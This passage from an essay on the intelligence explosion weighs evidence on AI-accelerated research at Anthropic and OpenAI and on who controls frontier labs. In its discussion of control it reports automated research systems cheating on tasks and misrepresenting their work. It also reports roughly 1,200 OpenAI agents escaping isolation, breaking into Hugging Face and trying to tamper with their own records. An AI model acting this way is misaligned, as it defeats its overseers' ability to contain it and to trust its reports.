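A more recent objection is that intelligence cannot speed up real-world testing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examines this limit with a simulation in which an artificial investigator searches for hypotheses that work. With a certain probability it picks the most useful one available, and otherwise it picks at random. More intelligence raises that probability, but testing a hypothesis takes the same time regardless of intelligence.

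Luuk sets the probability at 0.1 for an ordinary investigator and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The superintelligent investigator can therefore be at most nine times as fast, and in six simulated settings it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Slow tests held back even a perfect chooser, which took 9.4 units of time in a digital setting where each test took one unit, and 902 units in a physical setting where each test took a hundred.

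The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no investigator can be more than ten times as good as one that starts at 0.1. A cleverer scientist might also invent a quicker test or do without one, which the simulation does not allow. Luuk's point about slow tests is sounder, and it is a serious objection to expecting superintelligence to produce new medicines or materials within days. It applies less to AI research, most of which takes place on computers, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work weakens the bottleneck.

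Luuk found that when some steps in the digital setting needed slow authorisation, the superintelligent investigator's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because a fast researcher loses more by waiting than a slow one does. A controlling elite could therefore slow an intelligence explosion by requiring its approval, even without understanding the research, as long as the machines could not get round it and no competitor skipped the approvals.

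### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to estimate r from the history of computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.2, and the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1, to about 0.7 and 0.4.

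The data are also weak. To estimate research effort, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision research. As a check, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, staff at 0.85 and computing power at 1.3. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for the rest, total input grew at about 1.15, which puts r just below 1.

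The most prominent recent defence of Good's argument, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), relies on the higher estimates. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at AI research add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

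The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way. Today's leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than current systems, which may be optimistic.

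Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues find that after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

This schedule depends on a surprising implication of the averaged results, that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord, following the usual economic model, assumes that it at most doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues also mention duplication as a source of diminishing returns. If doubling the workforce exactly doubled the speed, as in the worked example, then with the same r of about 1.4, progress would be ten times as fast after about 23 months, only six months later than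 in this schedule.

### Compute, data and long training runs

A shortage of computing power, or compute, would make a much bigger difference. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would not have millions of times as many chips. The estimates of r come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to chips. In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute stays fixed and accounts for two-thirds of research input. The effective r falls to a third of its estimated value, so an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.4 and one of 1.9 becomes about 0.6. Progress then slows instead of accelerating.

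This adjustment is the best quantitative reason to doubt a software-only explosion, but it depends on how far researchers can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this. But some techniques show their value only at full scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small gains with less.

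Even a severe bottleneck might allow a lot of acceleration before it takes hold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. That would rule out anything like infinite growth, but it is three times the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

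Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly overcome this shortage in mathematics and programming, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to suit this approach, because an AI agent can test a change and see the result quickly. Biology suits it less well, which makes Chalmers's correlation obstacle a practical concern. An explosion might produce systems superhuman at programming long before they are superhuman at medicine or politics.

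Some research tasks may resist automation and delay everything else. In one theoretical model, an explosion could still happen if automation elsewhere advanced quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks would cause such delays. They also judge that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

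That leaves the training runs themselves, which can take three months or more. Long runs slow progress, but they also help people stay in control, because somebody has to decide to start the next one. Chan and colleagues note that developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model. If developers replaced separate runs with continuous improvement, progress would no longer pause at the points where the people in charge could most easily stop it.

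## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI already use their own models to help build the next ones, so part of Good's loop exists. Both companies publish figures on how much of this work the models do, and these rose steeply during 2026. But most of the figures don't measure how fast AI improves, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on. In November 2026, an outside group that had seen Anthropic's internal data published an estimate of that speed.

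### What the companies count

Anthropic said its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code that it approved and added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. This share of "merged" code is the company's best-known figure, but it leaves out the work of deciding what to build and interpreting experiments. A page of routine tests may also add as much to the total as a page that contains a new training method.

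Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26% of its overall AI research and development (R&D) as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the result depends on how they interpreted "leads". A constant bias in the ratings would not explain the increase, but outsiders cannot check whether the bias was constant.

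OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

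Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and others that sometimes predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. One automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But the same systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

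### From a share of the work to a speed

If a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly, the project still takes the other 20 days. It is five times as fast as before, and no improvement in the automated part can make it any faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible gain in speed |
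|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These are upper limits. If the AI needs half as long as a person for its 80 days of work, the 100-day project takes 60 days and is only 1.7 times as fast. Writing 80% of the code is also much less than doing 80% of the research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making 80% of it instant saves 40 days in 100, which gives the same speedup.

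The table also shows why a modest gain now is weak evidence against a large one later. Automating 95% of research instead of 80% raises the limit fourfold, and automating 99% instead of 95% raises it another fivefold. A company could automate most of its research without speeding up much, and then speed up sharply as it automated the rest.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But researchers who can produce code with little effort may change how they work, for example by testing an idea they would once have discussed for a week. Thomas Kwa tried to allow for this in a 2026 note for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did before AI.

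If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half their time, even instant coding could only double their output of code, because they would still have to do the other work. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they can partly substitute one kind of work for the other, unless they are wasting much of the extra code. In one of Kwa's cases, substitution is difficult, and AI has to make coding at least 23 times as fast to explain the increase, which frees enough time to make a researcher 2.75 times as productive overall. In another, substitution is easy, and researchers spend almost all their time coding because it has become their most productive work.

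Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. He adds that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The calculation also depends on how much the extra code is worth, since a team might test many more ideas without finding many more good ones.

### What researchers say about themselves

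Anthropic has also asked its staff how much faster AI makes them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of two times for Claude Opus 4.6. The average estimate for the later Mythos model was four times. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

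Todd doubts the absolute numbers, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6 times when the fourfold estimate was made.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May shows how much the wording of a question matters. Participants said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be honest, because someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is faster at making charts, but nine of the charts may have little value. METR had expected speed to overstate value for this kind of reason, and it found tentative reasons to doubt the size of both answers.

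METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in the same month. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had relied partly on staff answers to judge the risk from automated research, and METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which matters because the people in command might be waiting for full automation before acting.

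### Doubts in the summer of 2026

Until the autumn, there was a good case that all this activity had changed the pace of progress very little. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. This did not mean it had found no acceleration. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

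Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' research more directly in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run, with an OpenAI model on one of the papers, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result suggests that an agent can do all the work measured by a count of merged code without producing research that a specialist would accept.

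In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The same month, Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. When r is below 1, a loop can speed up research for a while without sustaining itself.

Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique of this kind can speed up progress for a year or two even if people do all the research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI systems are accelerating their own development.

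### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and whether AI was the reason. It published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and the company's spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

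The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

METR's overall judgement was similar but less precise. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

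METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was still adding compute, but METR did not think it had begun to do so faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

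People were still doing much of the work. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The staff's account is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work, because a person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

The estimate depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In its technical report on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had already put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR arrived at 1.9 by including newer models. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, when Mythos arrived, and no other change in the rate.

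METR gives several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which are the easiest for AI developers to train for, and success on them does not always carry over to real work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests on a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. If a more typical rate were 25% higher, for instance, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

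It may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the process, and found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is relevant to the objection about compute bottlenecks but doesn't settle it. METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident in the result. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, whereas the objection assumes fixed compute.

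### The evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Its conclusions depended on the removed information, and METR could say so and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

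Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

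McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it would justify secrecy at every company, and more of it as the research became more dangerous. A regulator could see the evidence without publishing it, which would address his objection. For now, the few people who can judge whether an intelligence explosion is starting mostly work for the company where it would happen.

METR is fairly independent of Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It needs their cooperation to do this kind of work, which could make it more cautious about offending them. But in this case, its main finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

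### What it takes to double the pace

A doubling may be consistent with staff claims of a twelvefold gain, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, and she wrote the article in a personal capacity.

AI improves because companies train with more compute and researchers find methods that get more out of each unit of it. Cotra argues that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, methods must now contribute three, so their rate has to triple. If compute had contributed only half as much as methods, the rate would have to rise 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup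 and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with the same experiments, the rate of finding new methods grows with the square root of labour. Finding methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Keeping up that pace would take still more, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that they would need about ten times the labour, but calls this figure very uncertain.

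Cotra's figure matches the staff's estimate of twelve, but both numbers are uncertain. METR regarded the staff answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. Cotra's figure depends on how much experiments matter relative to labour. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the rate would take only about five times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

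Cotra's calculation helps explain why so much automation had little visible effect at first. On her assumptions, a company whose AI had doubled the effective labour of its researchers would find new methods only 1.4 times as fast, and its overall progress would speed up by about a fifth if compute and methods contributed equally. A speedup that small is easy to miss in a year of benchmark results.

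### Whether the earlier findings still stand

METR's report overturns the impression that AI had not noticeably accelerated its own development at Anthropic, but it does not show that everyone who expressed doubts in the summer was wrong. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, whereas Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research. An AI can be excellent at well-specified tasks and still produce open-ended research that specialists find unconvincing. Naam was writing about OpenAI, which METR did not investigate.

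A doubling also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a company could double its pace once and then hold steady. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising, and a single year of data is not enough to reliably distinguish the two. The recent increases in some growth rates are a reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion could still be correct.

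Anthropic's September statement comes closest to directly contradicting METR's estimate. Anthropic denied that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace, while METR's central estimate is just under a doubling from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The two findings therefore differ only slightly, and METR studied newer models. The evidence moved towards the threshold during the autumn without clearly crossing it.

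The threshold matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, refers to a similar one. According to Cotra, the policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than compute or some other input. In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

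Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. The second condition requires only a plausible attribution to AI, so the calculation above, which separates out AI's share, is stricter than the policy. But the baseline in the first condition is the fastest earlier rate, and METR compared the latest year with a period that may have been unusually slow. Against a faster baseline, the pace might not have doubled. Both readings are defensible, and Anthropic has to decide between them using evidence that it holds itself.

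In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, they crossed it months before anyone outside the company could have known. An elite that intends to stop an intelligence explosion in time depends on warnings like this, and even the people with the best data were unsure whether they had received one.

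### Has the singularity begun?

Several technology leaders have said that the singularity has begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn 2026), a Fortune article of 21 November, collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". The brothers who founded the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and said that humanity was in its "foothills".

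Jack Clark makes the fullest argument in a lecture he gave to the International Monetary Fund on 17 October, reproduced in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence includes AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, largely AI-designed drugs in clinical trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also thinks AI could reverse the long decline in research productivity.

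Nearly all of these people gain if others believe them. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Clark help to run companies that develop AI, and Stripe earns money from the new businesses that AI makes easier to start. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about a month after Clark's lecture, and rose 17% above their offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Clark openly calls himself both a narrator of AI's development and one of the people behind it. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, which METR's report partly supplies, but they do not make the claims false.

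Of the three elements, acceleration has the best evidence, though most of it comes from one company. Stripe's sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled. These figures are less convincing, since growth in business formation is not the same as accelerating technology. Part of that growth also reflects people starting one-person firms because AI agents can do the work of employees. Mathematics provides a better example. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through them, so AI is already producing results in that field faster than people can check them.

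The second element, the loss of human control, is largely missing. OpenAI's intern works under human direction, and Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Control has failed in some cases. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation during a test, coordinated with one another, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. Their operators lost control of them for a time, but people still controlled the course of AI development. Clark himself says humanity can share in the benefits if it shows foresight and restraint, which assumes that people can still choose.

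Some specialists underestimated how much progress would speed up in the past year. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But others had expected roughly what METR found, so this was an ordinary forecasting error, far short of Vinge's point beyond which nobody can predict events. Clark quotes Vinge, but Vinge required greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress, whereas Clark's evidence is only that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes alone.

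Under the common definition, the singularity has not begun. Clark's claim is easier to defend under Chalmers's loosest sense. Musk, Altman and Clark evidently see no conflict between announcing a singularity and still running the companies that are bringing it about. As they use the word, the fourth premise of the elite-control objection is false, because a singularity can begin while a small group is in charge.

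## Anthropic's voting control and restricted models: how few people hold the strongest AI

The first premise of the elite-control objection is that a small number of people will command the powerful bots. Many of the people who announced a singularity also run the companies that build the strongest AI, which seems to support this premise. But commanding an AI system is different from owning it or having access to it. Its owners are entitled to the profits. Its operators command it, which includes deciding how to train it. Its users can set it tasks within limits that the operators choose. One person can have ownership, command and access, but at the leading companies they often belong to different people.

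Anthropic is the best-documented case because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose who will control it. Its November 2026 offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, describes five classes of stock that largely separate financial stakes from voting power.

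| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Share in the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | Seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of board seats | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
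| E | Other employees | A few limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at that price. But *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists both companies as holders of Class N shares, so their larger investments do not let them vote for any directors.

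The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, which votes as a majority of them decide. Any four of the seven can therefore control the share's vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through personal shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven have about 61% of the vote when they all agree, and if they split four to three, the four can still outvote the other three and all other shareholders combined.

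Lichtenberg explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the way the Class A votes split, so the Class A holders in effect decide. Six founders can tie on a yes-or-no vote even if all of them vote, while seven can tie only if someone abstains.

Power inside Founder LLC would become more concentrated as founders left. With three remaining, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then move to staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers described in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

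Founders of technology companies often keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of all American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic is unusual in that a group of seven holds the founders' votes and somebody else chooses most of the directors.

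### What the trust can decide

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026, the four serving trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The company's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful.

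The trust's one share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in those elections. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to vote him out, or replace them with people who would. Popular AI's newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management. To stop a training run, they would therefore have to choose directors willing to order it, since they could not give the order themselves.

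The trust also has to fill its seats for this power to work. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the offering. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three trust directors and three others, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Dario Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority. The offering may have changed the rule on ties, but a vacancy would still leave the trust without a majority.

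It is unclear who can overrule the trust. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown otherwise. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders do this. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

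Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the later filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when enough employees support it.

The founders' jobs matter more than their votes in day-to-day decisions. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Financial Express lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer and Sam McCandlish as chief architect. The founders can plan the next training run without consulting shareholders. The Class F share mainly protects them from outside investors, while the trust's directors are best placed to remove them.

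On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure makes it easier for him to resist shareholders, but not customers or suppliers. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of revenue, International Business Times reports. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Even without voting shares, a partner could put pressure on the company by withholding chips or access to customers.

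### The five days Sam Altman was out of office

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is better evidence of how formal control works in a dispute. A nonprofit's board controlled the company. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority, and no investor had the votes to stop them.

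Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied the company's computing power and offered to hire the staff. By 22 November, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The directors had been unable to keep the company running without him. Apart from their views on Altman's leadership, the employees had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis had put at risk a planned share sale from which they stood to make a lot of money.

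A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls OpenAI. Under a restructuring in October 2025, it appoints every director of the business and can remove them, although it initially owned only about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft. This gives the foundation more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses only four directors. But when the restructuring took effect, almost the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they help to choose, so they are better placed to judge it independently.

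Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board. If its directors dismissed Amodei and most of the researchers left with him, the directors would control a company that could no longer do its work, and knowing this, they might never dismiss him.

However, employees have this influence only while they are hard to replace. If AI systems did most of the research, a threat to resign would matter much less, for the same reason that Kaczynski's "superfluous" masses could not win anything by going on strike. Several hundred people who currently have some say would therefore lose power to whoever had the legal right to run the AI systems. Chip suppliers would keep their influence.

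### Models that only some people may use

Operators also decide who else may use a system. For several years, the leading developers sold most of their best models to nearly anyone who would pay, but in 2026 they began to hold some back.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly technology companies and others that maintain important software. Anthropic reasoned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that defenders needed time to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

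OpenAI restricted only the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It began releasing Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September.

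Protecting hospitals and banks from hackers is a good reason to restrict a model. But the company that develops the model decides who counts as a defender. The organisations it chooses can use the model but cannot change its core behaviour, and the company can withdraw their access.

These restrictions do not apply to the developers themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also used models they had not released to anyone else. Restricted and unreleased models both widen the gap between what the public can use and what the developers can.

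### A billion users and several rivals

ChatGPT's users direct its daily work, but they do so within limits that OpenAI sets. The most obvious evidence against concentration is that there are over a billion of these users. Each one tells a copy of the model what to do, which is part of what the objection means by command, and someone who sets an AI agent to run a small business is in a real sense in charge of it. OpenAI can still change the limits, replace the model or close the account, and users have no say in what the next model will be able to do.

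Competition between developers is a better objection to the premise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies all train powerful models, so no single group controls all of them. But most of these developers are also led by a small group or one person. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it went public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which compares SpaceX with Anthropic and its seven founders.

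Perhaps a few hundred people in the world, including directors and senior managers, have a decisive say over the strongest models. That is few enough to count as a small elite, although they belong to rival groups.

Open-weight models are the clearest exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, and cannot recall them afterward. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same delay applied to hacking, restricting a model like Mythos Preview would keep comparable abilities from the public for only about four months.

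The delay may be longer in practice, because the estimate reflects general capability and open models may be further behind on a particular skill. The estimate also cannot include closed models that nobody outside the company has tested. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the public is about seven months behind.

Hardware also limits what open weights can achieve, because a person who downloads a model can't run as many copies of it as its developer can. OpenAI might run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers, while a university with the same weights might run a few hundred. This limit matters more for an intelligence explosion than for a single cyberattack.

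### What a four-month lag is worth

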